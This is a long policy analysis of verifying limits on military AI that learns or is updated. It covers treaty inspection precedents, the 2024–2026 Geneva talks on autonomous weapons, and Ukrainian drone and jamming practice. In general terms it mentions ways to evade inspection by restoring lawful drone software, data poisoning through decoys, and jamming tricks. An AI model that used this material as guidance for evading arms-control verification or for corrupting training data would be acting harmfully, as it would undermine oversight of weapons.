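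For suspected cheating at undeclared sites, the convention has a much stronger tool, the challenge inspection. Any party can demand one anywhere in another party's territory, and the other party has no right to refuse. No party requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Governments preferred less confrontational routes, probably because an inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser and invites a request in return. The accused state can also negotiate over what inspectors may see, and can keep them out of the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country. A state would find it difficult to clear out a chemical plant in that time, but could easily restore the lawful software on every drone at an air base.

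Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and by the middle of 2014 an international operation had shipped them abroad for destruction. This removed most of a large arsenal during a civil war, but Syria hadn't declared everything. International investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped chlorine on several towns and, in April 2017, sarin on Khan Shaykhun, where more than 80 people died. Syria denied this. The evidence included impurities in the sarin that matched an ingredient from Syria's stockpile.

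The consequences were modest. The parties suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, while Russia used its veto in the UN Security Council to protect its ally. After the Syrian government fell in December 2024, its successor let inspectors in. The OPCW said that more than 100 sites, besides the 26 Syria had declared, might have been part of the chemical weapons programme.

Nuclear inspectors once had the same weakness. Baker describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked the facilities that states declared but repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq carried out secret work in buildings next to those the inspectors visited, and other states learned how advanced it was only after defeating Iraq in 1991. Many states then accepted a stronger agreement that gives inspectors access to nearly any location at a day's notice. Unlike challenge inspections, this right has been used. In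 Iran, inspectors took samples at three suspect sites and found uranium particles at all of them, which Iran struggled to explain.

### A ban on germs without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 with no verification measures. A state that suspected another of a violation could consult it or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

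The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then enlarged its biological weapons programme. From the mid-1970s, much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially developed vaccines and other medical products and employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a leak from the plant but couldn't prove it, and outside scientists disagreed about the cause for years.

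Better evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the Biopreparat institutes and described the programme after defecting to Britain in 1989. British and American experts visited four sites in January 1991 and saw equipment that was hard to explain as civilian, but their hosts denied everything. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992. Russia then agreed to further visits, which stopped in the mid-1990s without reaching its military laboratories.

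The Soviet anthrax programme is the closest parallel to software that changes. The forbidden work used the same equipment and training as permitted work, and a state that kept a small culture and the knowledge of how to grow it could destroy the rest and start again later. Keeping a copy of a trained model is even easier. But drone inspectors would have two advantages. Armies lose drones in combat, and an enemy who recovers one may be able to read its memory, whereas Soviet anthrax bombs were not being captured. Learning software also has little military value until it is installed across a fleet, which involves more people than a laboratory does, and any of them might reveal a violation.

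From 1995 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add a protocol on compliance. Brugger's *U.S. BWC Protocol Policy Still Unclear With Talks Short on Time* describes the compromise text that the chairman, Tibor Tóth, put forward in March 2001. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected it that July, saying it would "not improve our ability to verify compliance" and would put security and business secrets at risk (*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). He would not support the text "even with changes", according to another Arms Control Association report, and the talks collapsed.

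Mahley's first objection depends on what "verify" means. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States considers a treaty verifiable if it can detect a violation with high confidence before the violation becomes a significant military threat. This is close to the earlier condition that detection and response must fit within the breakout time. By that standard no agreement on dual-use biology is verifiable, and the protocol's supporters never said theirs was. They wanted more openness, so that a state with a secret programme would have to tell more lies and keep them consistent. A limit on learning software would face the same argument. The two American objections also conflict, because inspections strong enough to answer the first would have made the second worse.

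The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention returned to verification in 2022, when they set up a working group with compliance and verification among its seven topics, as CBW Events reported in *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). The group's ninth session ended in August 2026 with a brief procedural report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), and a tenth was due to open on 7 December. The convention still has no inspectors, fifty-four years after it opened for signature.

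### Which methods would work on software

Baker's overall finding is more hopeful than these cases might suggest. Nuclear arms control has produced three kinds of verification: for states that promise not to build nuclear weapons, for American and Russian missiles, and for nuclear tests. The strongest system of each kind has no known major failure. Baker acknowledges that this record is limited, because undetected violations wouldn't appear in it and because neither Washington nor Moscow is widely thought to have tried the most serious violation, keeping far more long-range weapons than a treaty allowed.

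Baker argues from this history that states could learn to verify rules on training large AI models, at least when training takes thousands of specialised chips. Few factories can make such chips, inspectors could count the chips, and each chip might keep a tamper-evident record of its activity. States would first need inspection methods that protect their secrets. They would also need a modest early system they could strengthen later, much as the superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Baker did most of this research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team, but the reasoning rests on public treaty records that anyone can check.

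Baker limits the argument to training that needs a great deal of computing, so it covers only part of the problem of weapons that adapt. It could apply when an army retrains a large model in a data centre, but not when a small drone retrains its model on its own chip. Baker also says nuclear arms control has no obvious equivalent to checking software.

Inspectors can still count drones, but only if the treaty counts something physical. They can count airframes but not files, which a state can copy as often as it likes. The START I approach might help. The parties could agree to count every drone whose chip can rewrite its own model as a learning drone, whatever software it carries. That rule would also have caught something like the Mogami's gun mountings. But like a cap on airframes, it would catch drones that never learn.

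The IAEA inspects nuclear facilities every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn the material there into a weapon. Applying the same reasoning to software that a state has already prepared in secret would mean inspecting it every few hours.

Physical signatures don't carry over well to AI. Neutrons and the impurities in sarin were by-products that the owner couldn't easily remove, and each was evidence of something important. A changed model file doesn't reveal what the change does. The IAEA can partly deal with ambiguous evidence by reporting a state when it is merely unable to verify compliance, and a treaty could treat missing or altered software records the same way. In practice, Baker notes, the agency mostly keeps such reports for cases where the evidence is fairly clear.

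Access may be less of an obstacle than governments claim. States have let inspectors work near centrifuges and missile warheads, and according to a 1998 IAEA history, there was no known proven leak of confidential inspection data. The inspectors at Votkinsk never entered the factory, because every missile had to leave through a gate they could watch. Similarly, when an army sends updates from its servers to its drones, a monitor at the transfer point could log each version without reading it. This would miss changes made by on-board learning, because they happen on the drone itself.

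## The negotiating record on weapons that learn

States have never agreed on a binding limit for military software that adapts. They came closest with one clause in a draft on autonomous weapons, which a Group of Governmental Experts discussed in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The group met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. It had to agree by consensus on the elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a working draft as the talks went on.

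The *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), dated 18 December, addresses weapons that learn in paragraph 7C of part III. Under that paragraph, states should ensure that a weapon can't "significantly" change its own mission parameters unless a person intervenes. It names "real-time machine learning" as one way such a change could happen.

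The clause would stop the attack drone from enlarging its marked area or adding trucks to its targets, but not from learning to recognise a tank covered in tyres. The wording was also soft, since it was only that states "should" take the measure, which was one of five examples of how to keep human control. The draft had no legal force.

Two other provisions in the December draft were relevant to adaptation. One prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if its users can't anticipate and limit its effects as international humanitarian law, the law on conduct in war, requires. That could cover a drone whose on-board learning had made it unpredictable. The other recommended a legal review of any modification that significantly affects how a weapon finds and engages targets. It applied to updates as well as to on-board learning, so it would probably have covered retraining a model on pictures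 of tyre-covered tanks.

### How the clause disappeared

The chair discussed the draft online on 28 January 2026 with observers, who include states outside the convention, international organisations and campaign groups. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* (Acheson, 2026) reports objections to the word "significantly" and to the machine-learning wording. "Significantly" would let a system alter its own limits slightly, and the draft set no threshold for how much was too much. The reference to machine learning showed which kind of change the drafters had in mind, but it added little to the obligation because the clause already covered any change a system makes by itself.

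Delegations discussed the draft again from 2 to 6 March. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, calls this session the final stretch. On its second day, Reuters published an interview with in den Bosch, who called progress on rules urgent (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*). UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists further drafts dated 5 June, 7 July and 3 September.

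Over these months the drafters changed the word for a modification large enough to matter. In December it was "significant". By the last session, which opened on 31 August, the paragraph on legal reviews used "substantial", which several delegations disliked. In the debate of 2 September, transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the British delegate proposed "material", a standard already familiar to lawyers who review weapons. The 3 September draft by In den Bosch used "material" throughout. He told delegations that morning that words such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous, and mentioned paragraph 37D as one of the places he had changed, according to the United Nations transcript.

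Paragraph 37D, apparently the successor to 7C, had become 36D by the following afternoon, when Türkiye's delegate spoke about it. Türkiye makes and exports armed drones, and its delegate wanted its reading of the text on record before the group adopted anything. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, the delegate said that 36D doesn't rule out autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a person has already authorised. On this reading, a drone could choose its own route to the marked area. The delegate added that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data.

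The chair then suspended the meeting until 7.30 that evening, and the group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, in the early hours of 5 September. The clause seems to have disappeared in between. At a preparatory meeting the following week, France's delegate listed elements absent from the report, including limits on a system's ability to modify its mission parameters and legal reviews of modified systems. The American delegate confirmed that the reviews had been left out, saying that the group had run out of time to agree on when and how states should review modifications. Both statements are in the United Nations transcript of that meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

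The French list reached the transcript through an interpreter and speech-recognition software, so its exact wording deserves little weight. But the list is specific, and France had supported the draft and had no obvious reason to understate what the group achieved. It is harder to find out who wanted the clause removed. In den Bosch had moved the paragraphs on human control, including the one containing this clause, to an informal evening meeting on 3 September, and UNODA lists no formal session on the morning of 4 September. Delegates could therefore object to the clause without a public record.

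### What else the final days removed

In den Bosch had already deleted a paragraph that mattered more for arms control in the ordinary sense. In the December draft, states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that they can't use lawfully. He explained on 3 September that some delegations wouldn't accept "shall", because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already had. He left the subject to future negotiations.

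Delegates from Austria, Brazil, Belgium and New Zealand, among others, regretted the deletion. Germany's ambassador said that manufacture and transfer remained part of any future negotiation, according to that afternoon's United Nations transcript. The day before, Ukraine's delegate had asked whether the paragraph was meant to be as absolute as the bans on weapons of mass destruction. If so, the delegate argued, it needed the same wording, and if not, the group was creating a new standard without defining its limits. Without the paragraph, the text mostly concerned how armies use these weapons, and rules on use have a poor record.

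| Provision | Draft of December 2025 | What happened in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A weapon changing its own mission parameters | States should prevent significant changes without human intervention | Still under discussion on 4 September; absent from the final report, according to France |
| Legal review of modified weapons | States should review changes with a significant impact on targeting or effects | No agreement, according to France and the United States |
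| Effects that users can't anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | Not recognised in the final version, according to Brazil |
| Manufacture, stockpiling and transfer of unlawful systems | States "shall refrain" | Deleted by the chair on 3 September |
| Predictability, reliability and traceability | Not mentioned | In the draft of 3 September, then removed |

Brazil's delegate complained that the text had dropped references to predictability, reliability and traceability that were in every earlier version. One earlier version, the December draft, contains none of those words, but their loss still matters for software that changes. Britain's delegate had explained that traceability means being able to reconstruct a system's data and the logic behind its outputs. For a learning drone, that would include the stored notes and old parameter files an investigator would need after a bad strike.

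Austria's delegate told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had proposed many changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. The American delegate called the same week a success and said the experts only needed more time on some legal questions. These accounts are compatible, since a delegation can have a real legal objection and raise it too late for anyone to answer.

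The group did agree to define an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operator, in a way that results in loss of life. In den Bosch recorded the group's understanding that what a system can do counts, whatever its designers meant it for. Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that when a weapon works through a network, different sensors and computers may take part in each strike, so nobody can always say in advance which of them belong to the weapon. On this reading, a server that retrains a drone's model between flights might count as part of the weapon, though the delegates probably did not have that in mind.

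### What governments said they wanted

Russia's delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions, arguing that international humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI. The delegate also said that autonomous weapons have large advantages and could reduce harm in war, and that each state should choose its own form of human control.

Existing law is enough only if it covers technologies its drafters never imagined. Russia's delegate therefore asked on 3 September to restore a phrase saying the law applies "regardless of the technology used". The American delegate objected that some rules do depend on technology, such as those on mines and incendiary weapons. This objection is hard to reconcile with Russia's conclusion that existing law is enough, because states wrote those special rules when they thought the general ones were insufficient. Both governments resisted a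 treaty in November, but they didn't share a legal argument against it.

In September the United States asked for a multi-year mandate, more meeting days and subgroups on technical questions. To build confidence, it also proposed that states voluntarily exchange information on how they apply the law to these weapons. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that the United States later proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement.

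India's delegate didn't want rules to hold back legitimate research or stigmatise new technology, and said states face different security situations. India also wanted time to continue discussions and warned against parallel talks that might produce a second set of rules.

China's public statements in September were short. Its delegate said on 3 September that some concerns about specific paragraphs remained unanswered, without naming them, and later called for a mandate that everyone could accept. A working paper that China submitted to the group in 2018 says more about learning. It proposed five traits for the weapons under discussion. Two of these were that the weapon could learn from its environment and expand its capabilities beyond what people expect, and that nobody could stop it once it had started. A ban on weapons with all five traits would leave out almost any learning drone an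 army might want, because a drone with an off switch would not meet the definition.

Much of the argument in the final session concerned control. Israel's delegate objected to the phrase "human judgment and control" because it could suggest continuous supervision, whereas people may exercise judgment earlier, when they design a system or plan its mission. Singapore's delegate gave the example of air defence against missiles that arrive within seconds, too fast for an operator to intervene. The draft eventually used "control and human judgment" instead, which Israel and Britain preferred.

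The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to uphold the law of war, accepted part of this argument. According to the United Nations transcript of 1 September, its delegate said the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. That leaves some room for on-board learning if the people using the drone can still anticipate and limit what it will do.

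But the ICRC regarded the measures limiting targets, area, duration and the like as a minimum for every autonomous weapon. Canada's delegate replied that they were neither existing obligations nor a list that states must follow in full. The ICRC also wanted to restore the number of engagements, which had dropped out of the text after December. In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) had singled out the definition and the prohibitions as provisions to keep.

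The states seeking a treaty argued that further discussion would achieve little. Austria's delegate said that another mandate to deliberate wouldn't settle the open questions, and that countries would meanwhile interpret the law in many ways. New Zealand wanted lasting common obligations, and Mexico argued that the law had to change as fast as the technology.

Their numbers grew quickly. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft (Varella 2025, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*). A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 supporters of negotiations, 70 of them parties to the convention, which is a majority of its members. By the middle of the November conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The three counts don't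 measure exactly the same thing, but support clearly grew.

Singapore's delegate replied that a premature treaty without the states that build these weapons would hardly be effective. The same concern is the main reason to stay in the CCW, where the military powers take part and any one of them can block a decision.

### The mandate of November 2026

The review conference ended just before five in the morning on Saturday 21 November, after an all-night session. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had led the push for states to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, attributes the plan's failure to Russian objections. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes it to opposition from both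 Russia and the United States.

The conference instead told the expert group to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may or may not create legal obligations. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), the work will continue until 2028, and the group itself will recommend whether the text should be binding. Because the group works by consensus, a single party that opposes a treaty can block a recommendation to make the text binding.

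Newspapers described the outcome as either a collapse or the opening of a path to a pact, and both descriptions have some merit. Until now the group could only list elements of an instrument, but its task for the next two years is to write one. France and the United States both named modified weapons as a subject for further work, so the group may well return to the rules it lost in September. But the states that refused to commit to a treaty can refuse again in 2028.

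### A text without inspectors

The December draft did not provide for international verification. States were to review their own weapons, exchange practices voluntarily if security and commercial secrecy allowed, and maintain "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate possible violations. A treaty with these provisions would rank at or near the bottom of Wan and colleagues' scale of oversight.

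Nothing suggests that a later draft added inspections. On 3 September, In den Bosch trimmed the paragraph on internal investigations to avoid interfering in states' internal affairs. When he presented the final report, he listed its definition, legal rules, requirements for human control, steps to reduce risk and provisions on accountability, but didn't mention compliance checks.

One passage in the transcripts seems to contradict this, but the most likely explanation is a mistranslation. France's delegate praised the report for containing "verification measures", but was speaking French, in which *contrôle* can mean either control or checking. The phrase also comes between the prohibitions and the steps to reduce risk, which is where the report deals with human control.

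The absence of inspectors is less surprising than it would be in a missile treaty, because many delegations saw their task as explaining how the law of war applies to a new kind of weapon. That law has always relied mainly on states to police their own armies. Rivals that limited adaptation would want outside checks in addition to self-policing, and Türkiye's statement about source code suggests how at least one government would respond to a request for them.

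### Promises outside the CCW

States have gone further on learning software in non-binding documents. The United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and nearly 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024, though China and Russia had not. Under the declaration, states should ensure that critical safety features haven't degraded in military AI that learns by itself or receives continuous updates, for example by monitoring it. This covers more kinds of adaptation than clause 7C did, and it also applies to systems that aren't weapons. But states don't have to show each other what their monitoring finds.

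A second series of promises comes from summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM. The United States and China both endorsed the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. China did not endorse the next document, agreed in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

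The A Coruña declaration was not legally binding, so major powers' decision not to sign it weakens the idea that they object only to binding commitments. But it doesn't show that they object to limits on adaptation, because the declaration covered military AI in general, and a new government may decline to sign simply because its predecessor favored such documents.

### Whether expected advantage explains the refusals

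In the models, a state that expects to win a race refuses a limit unless somebody compensates it. At first sight, the talks fit this pattern. AFP's report *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) describes the countries that have the technology, including the United States and Russia, as reluctant, while most states favoured a binding agreement. Russia's delegate spoke openly of advantages, but those on record are humanitarian and don't include winning wars.

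Several governments don't fit the theory. France has a large arms industry, yet it was ready for a negotiating mandate and wanted more work on systems that modify their own mission parameters. Ukraine has more recent experience of adapting drones in war than almost any other country, yet its delegate called the review of modified weapons an important safeguard against misuse and wanted "must" instead of "should" for measures against bias. Perhaps Ukraine thought these rules would limit it little, or hoped they would restrain Russia more. But if the theory can explain support as easily as refusal, the talks are not much of a test of it.

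A government can also have the technology without expecting to be ahead. Russia and the United States could be thinking of different rivals, or each could fear being the only one to comply. After the A Coruña summit, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments face a prisoner's dilemma because they want responsible limits but don't want to restrict themselves while their adversaries carry on. This describes a race between evenly matched rivals rather than one with a clear leader. Public statements in Geneva can't show which kind of race governments think they are in, because a delegate would give much the same speech in either case.

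Support for a treaty is weak evidence too. A state that makes no autonomous weapons gives up nothing, at least for now, by backing a treaty, and a state that makes them could back one in public while expecting Russia to block it. A vote outside the CCW would be more revealing, because supporters would then have to decide whether to sign and ratify.

The bargaining over particular sentences probably reveals more than the general speeches. On 4 September, Türkiye's delegate was prepared to accept a clause on mission parameters, which would limit what a weapon may change, provided it did not restrict autonomous functions operating within limits set by people. In the same statement, the delegate rejected any duty to hand over source code or training data. This position fits Coe and Vaynman's account, in which fear of what inspection would reveal prevents deals, at least as well as it fits an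 explanation based on expected advantage.

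## What armed forces field and how quickly they change it

The argument that states will refuse to limit adaptive weapons depends on adaptation giving those states a military advantage. The war in Ukraine is the best place to check this, because two large armies have been countering each other's drones there since 2022. But soldiers hide methods that work, manufacturers advertise their products, and much of the public evidence about Russian drones comes from Ukrainians.

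### Countermeasures that last a few months

Small drones usually need a radio link to a pilot, and long-range ones mostly navigate by satellite. The Russian and Ukrainian armies both jam these signals by transmitting interference on the same frequencies. *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026) describes a Ukrainian unit that noticed some Russian drones turn back when they lose their signal and fly on when it returns. The unit keeps these drones circling until they run out of fuel by switching its jammer on and off. For a time, it could also send a false command that made drones disconnect from their operators and fall. The unit's commander expects soldiers to identify unfamiliar signals, try out countermeasures and tell other units what works. Thomas Withington, an electronic warfare analyst, told the reporters that any advantage is temporary because somebody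 always develops a countermeasure.

It is less clear how long an advantage lasts. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months* reports that the drone campaigner Maria Berlinska said technology at the front can now change within several months. She was speaking at a forum co-organised by Ukraine's association of defence manufacturers, whose members gain when the army keeps buying new equipment.

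Several of the biggest recent changes were to hardware, so they don't count as adaptation in the sense used here. An antenna with several elements can block signals from a jammer's direction, and each extra element lets it block roughly one more jammer. Russia has been fitting larger antennas of this kind to its Shahed attack drones. Intelligence officials and experts say Ukraine now needs about twice as many jammers to stop each drone (Livingstone, 2026, *Russia is giving its drones bigger antennas to beat Ukrainian jamming*).

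Ukraine's National Guard avoids jamming by using drones that trail a long fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands in place of a radio signal. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that the share of its drones using these cables rose from about 20% to 70%.

After Ukraine learned to shoot down as many as 90% of Russia's propeller-driven Shahed drones, Russia responded with jet-powered versions that reach 500 kilometres an hour. Russia's use of jet drones grew sixfold in three months, according to a Reuters analysis of Ukrainian military data reported in Digi.no's *Russiske jetdrevne droner skaper store problemer for Ukraina*. A deputy commander of a Ukrainian army corps said his side had lost the initiative.

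A treaty on software would not have restricted any of these three changes, so states would find it easier to accept, but it would do less to slow the arms race.

Software has changed as well. A Ukrainian defence adviser says Russian drones can now navigate by comparing the ground below with stored map images (Murdoch, 2026, *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*). In 2025, CSIS described Ukrainian long-range drones that navigate in much the same way. The drone carries the images from the start and doesn't have to learn anything in flight, so this is a software update.

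### Retraining on pictures of the war

Ukrainian engineers frequently retrain their target-recognition models because Russian troops keep changing their decoys and camouflage. The government has made this easier by sharing its data with companies. *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026) describes Dataroom, a secure system in which Ukrainian companies can train and test their algorithms. By June, more than 100 companies had access, according to the defence ministry (UNN, *Понад 100 українських компаній отримали доступ до бойових даних для навчання ШІ*).

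Another platform, Avengers Labs, collects images of tanks, artillery, infantry and drones from thousands of cameras and infrared sensors. In August, Britain became the first foreign country to gain access. Up to 12 British companies will be able to train models on five million frames of combat footage, but the data can't leave the platform, according to *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026).

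These arrangements are good evidence that armies value retraining, but weak evidence that it works. Ukraine's defence ministry says that systems trained on Avengers data analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time (Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). Judging that claim would require knowing how many of those targets soldiers would have found anyway and how often the software mistakes a tractor for a tank. Enabled Intelligence, an American company, plans to train drone software on 500,000 hours of footage from the war (Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*), but a plan is even weaker evidence that retraining works.

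In the earlier model, a state that fields learning drones first gains a head start, *h*. The trade in data now lets Britain gain some of that head start without fighting. If data spreads this way, a leader's advantage may not last as long, but more states will have something to lose from a limit.

CSIS reports that rivals can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, while encryption makes its software much harder to copy. A lead in software may therefore last longer than a lead in hardware. Encryption also limits the evidence that recovered drones could provide about treaty compliance, because an army that recovers an enemy drone may be unable to read its memory.

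Only about 0.5% of the drones Ukraine began buying in 2024 had AI features (10,000 out of nearly two million). The share has probably grown since, but *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, found that AI was still used mostly for narrow tasks, such as guiding a drone over the last few hundred metres after a pilot has chosen the target. Some of the systems that Ukrainians call AI follow a patch of contrast in the camera image and have no trained model to retrain.

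### Jammers that meet an unfamiliar signal

On-board learning is better suited to electronic warfare than to attack drones, which mostly lack quick feedback. When the Ukrainian unit jams a drone, it can see within seconds whether the drone turns back. A machine could use that feedback to try several signals and remember which one worked.

Kostiuk and colleagues describe an intermediate method, in which soldiers record an enemy signal, then use software to examine it and program a precise countermeasure. This is a fast update if people approve the countermeasure before sending it to the jammers. In the more ambitious "cognitive" electronic warfare, the system itself chooses its frequencies and data protocols as the enemy changes. Around 2010, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began funding work on jammers that learn in the field. Kostiuk and colleagues recommend that Ukraine plan for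 cognitive systems, which suggests that its army doesn't yet have many. A system would count as learning on board if it stored what worked against a new drone and used it the next day, but not if it only chose the clearest frequency from a fixed list.

A jammer that learns would probably fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon that the expert group agreed on in Geneva, because that definition covers engagements that result in loss of life. A treaty that used this definition could leave out the military systems that benefit most from learning.

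### Language models at headquarters

Armies have also begun to use commercial language models for planning and intelligence. Simmons-Edler and colleagues used public data up to 2024 to compile a list of 26 military AI systems. The list includes Defense Llama, an American tool for command, targeting and writing reports, and ChatBIT, a Chinese military model, both of which had been demonstrated but not deployed. Developers built both on Llama, a family of models that the American company Meta released openly. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reports that Chinese researchers have since used a DeepSeek model to generate military simulations.

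New versions could arrive quickly. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the Pentagon to make the latest models available within 30 days of their public release. The Pentagon may not meet that target, but even partial success would mean that the software staff officers use for advice changes several times a year. Each new version can replace billions of parameters, and the company that trains it knows more about what changed than the army does. The Pentagon also wants to use AI to help write its software. Procedures for this took effect on 8 September (Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*) and could shorten the time between updates to many other systems.

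A rule about weapons would not cover a language model that drafts plans, because the model isn't a weapon. Yet it may influence more strikes than any single drone does. A state could comply with a strict limit on its drones and still change how it chooses targets by installing a new model at headquarters.

### Whether any fielded weapon learns in combat

On-board learning in fielded weapons is poorly documented and probably rare. The best-described Ukrainian systems run software that engineers prepared beforehand. For example, the company Swarmer used data from more than 82,000 combat missions to train software that coordinates small groups of drones. A guidance module from another Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, continually redraws the outline of a moving truck during an attack. This is ordinary tracking rather than learning, because the data from one truck doesn't change how the drone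 responds to the next.

Most attack drones destroy themselves when they hit a target, so anything they have learned is lost unless they transmit it first, and jamming may prevent that. On-board learning makes more sense for machines that survive, such as reconnaissance drones, gun turrets, jammers and underwater drones.

Secrecy limits how much anyone can conclude from the lack of known cases. An army would have good reason to hide a weapon that learns after deployment, and video of the weapon's strikes wouldn't show that it learns. Simmons-Edler and colleagues record whether each system on their list is in development, demonstrated or deployed, but not whether it learns after deployment.

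### How much the changes help

According to a CSIS study based on interviews with officials and manufacturers, Ukrainian drones hit their targets about 10–20% of the time under manual control and about 70–80% of the time with autonomous navigation. These figures don't come from a controlled trial in which similar crews attacked similar targets with and without the new system.

The gain from autonomous navigation also depends on how skilled the pilots already were. Highly skilled pilots succeed 30–50% of the time, so it would improve their results by a factor of 1.4 to 2.7, whereas CSIS puts the usual improvement at three to four times. A "hit" can mean landing within a reasonable distance of the chosen point, which may disable a tank without destroying it. CSIS adds that armies now need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine, but this follows from the same success rates and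 is not separate evidence. A 12% success rate means about eight attempts per hit, and a 75% rate means about 1.3.

A larger problem is that the comparison measures autonomy rather than adaptation. It shows what happens when an army adds a guidance system, which could then stay the same for years. To measure the value of adaptation, an army would have to test last month's model and this month's model on drones sent against the same disguised tanks. Ukrainian companies may well have run such tests, but they have good reason to keep the results from Russia.

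The evidence is better on what happens to a weapon that falls behind enemy countermeasures. Kostiuk and colleagues report that Russian electronic warfare cut the accuracy of Excalibur, an American satellite-guided artillery shell, from 70% to 6% in Ukraine in 2023. They cite an interview with experts from Dignitas, the foundation that Berlinska co-founded, so the figure and her estimate of how fast technology changes aren't fully independent. Even a fall half as large would be a serious loss for an army that had relied on the shell.

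Other claims are about drones in general. Schmidt, a former head of Google, and a co-author (2025) attribute 90% of destroyed Russian tanks and armoured vehicles and 80% of Russian casualties to Ukrainian drones. They disclose that Schmidt invests in companies that supply drones to Ukraine. Many of those drones had a human pilot and no trained model, so even exact figures would reveal little about adaptation. A paper from the Australian Army Research Centre argues that countries with faster cycles of innovation are best placed to keep an edge over rivals of similar strength. That is plausible, but an edge depends on being faster than the enemy, who is also trying to speed up.

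If Withington is right that every advantage is temporary, the contest between Ukraine and Russia is closer to the even race in the earlier models than to the lopsided one, and both countries would gain from a limit if both kept it. But the fall in Excalibur's accuracy suggests that a state could lose a great deal within months if it stopped adapting and its rival did not, so it would want strong evidence that its rival had stopped too.

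The adoption of AI weapons doesn't prove that they work well. Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggest that governments may overestimate what these weapons can do because they fear investing too little. Two armies can therefore each buy adaptive systems mainly because the other is buying them.

### The costs of constant change

Every change can also make a weapon worse. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that engineers who repeatedly tune a model for one setting may weaken it elsewhere. In their example, a model trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate parts of Europe might perform badly in the tropics. Retraining on images from Ukraine carries this risk for any army that expects to fight somewhere else. Kostiuk and colleagues give NATO a similar warning, because a future war is unlikely to have the same geography, climate or countermeasures as the one in Ukraine.

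The enemy can also try to corrupt the data. If Russian troops know that Ukrainian companies retrain on recent footage, they could display decoys that train the model on a false pattern, such as that a certain kind of netting means a vehicle is empty. This risk is inferred from how retraining works, and there may be no public record of it happening in the war. Drones that learn on board would be the easiest to deceive, because nobody would look at the images before the drone acted on them.

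Soldiers don't necessarily want the most adaptable machine. The front-line troops whom Kostiuk and colleagues interviewed were wary of drone swarms, and units that use Swarmer's software usually fly only three to eight drones at once. The obstacles to using swarms include unreliable communications, crowded networks, higher costs and the difficulty of using AI in fast-changing combat. The maker of VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian guidance system, promotes a program that always responds the same way to the same image. This is marketing, but it suggests that customers value predictability. Because these reservations are about swarms and complex AI, they are only indirect evidence of how soldiers view systems that learn.

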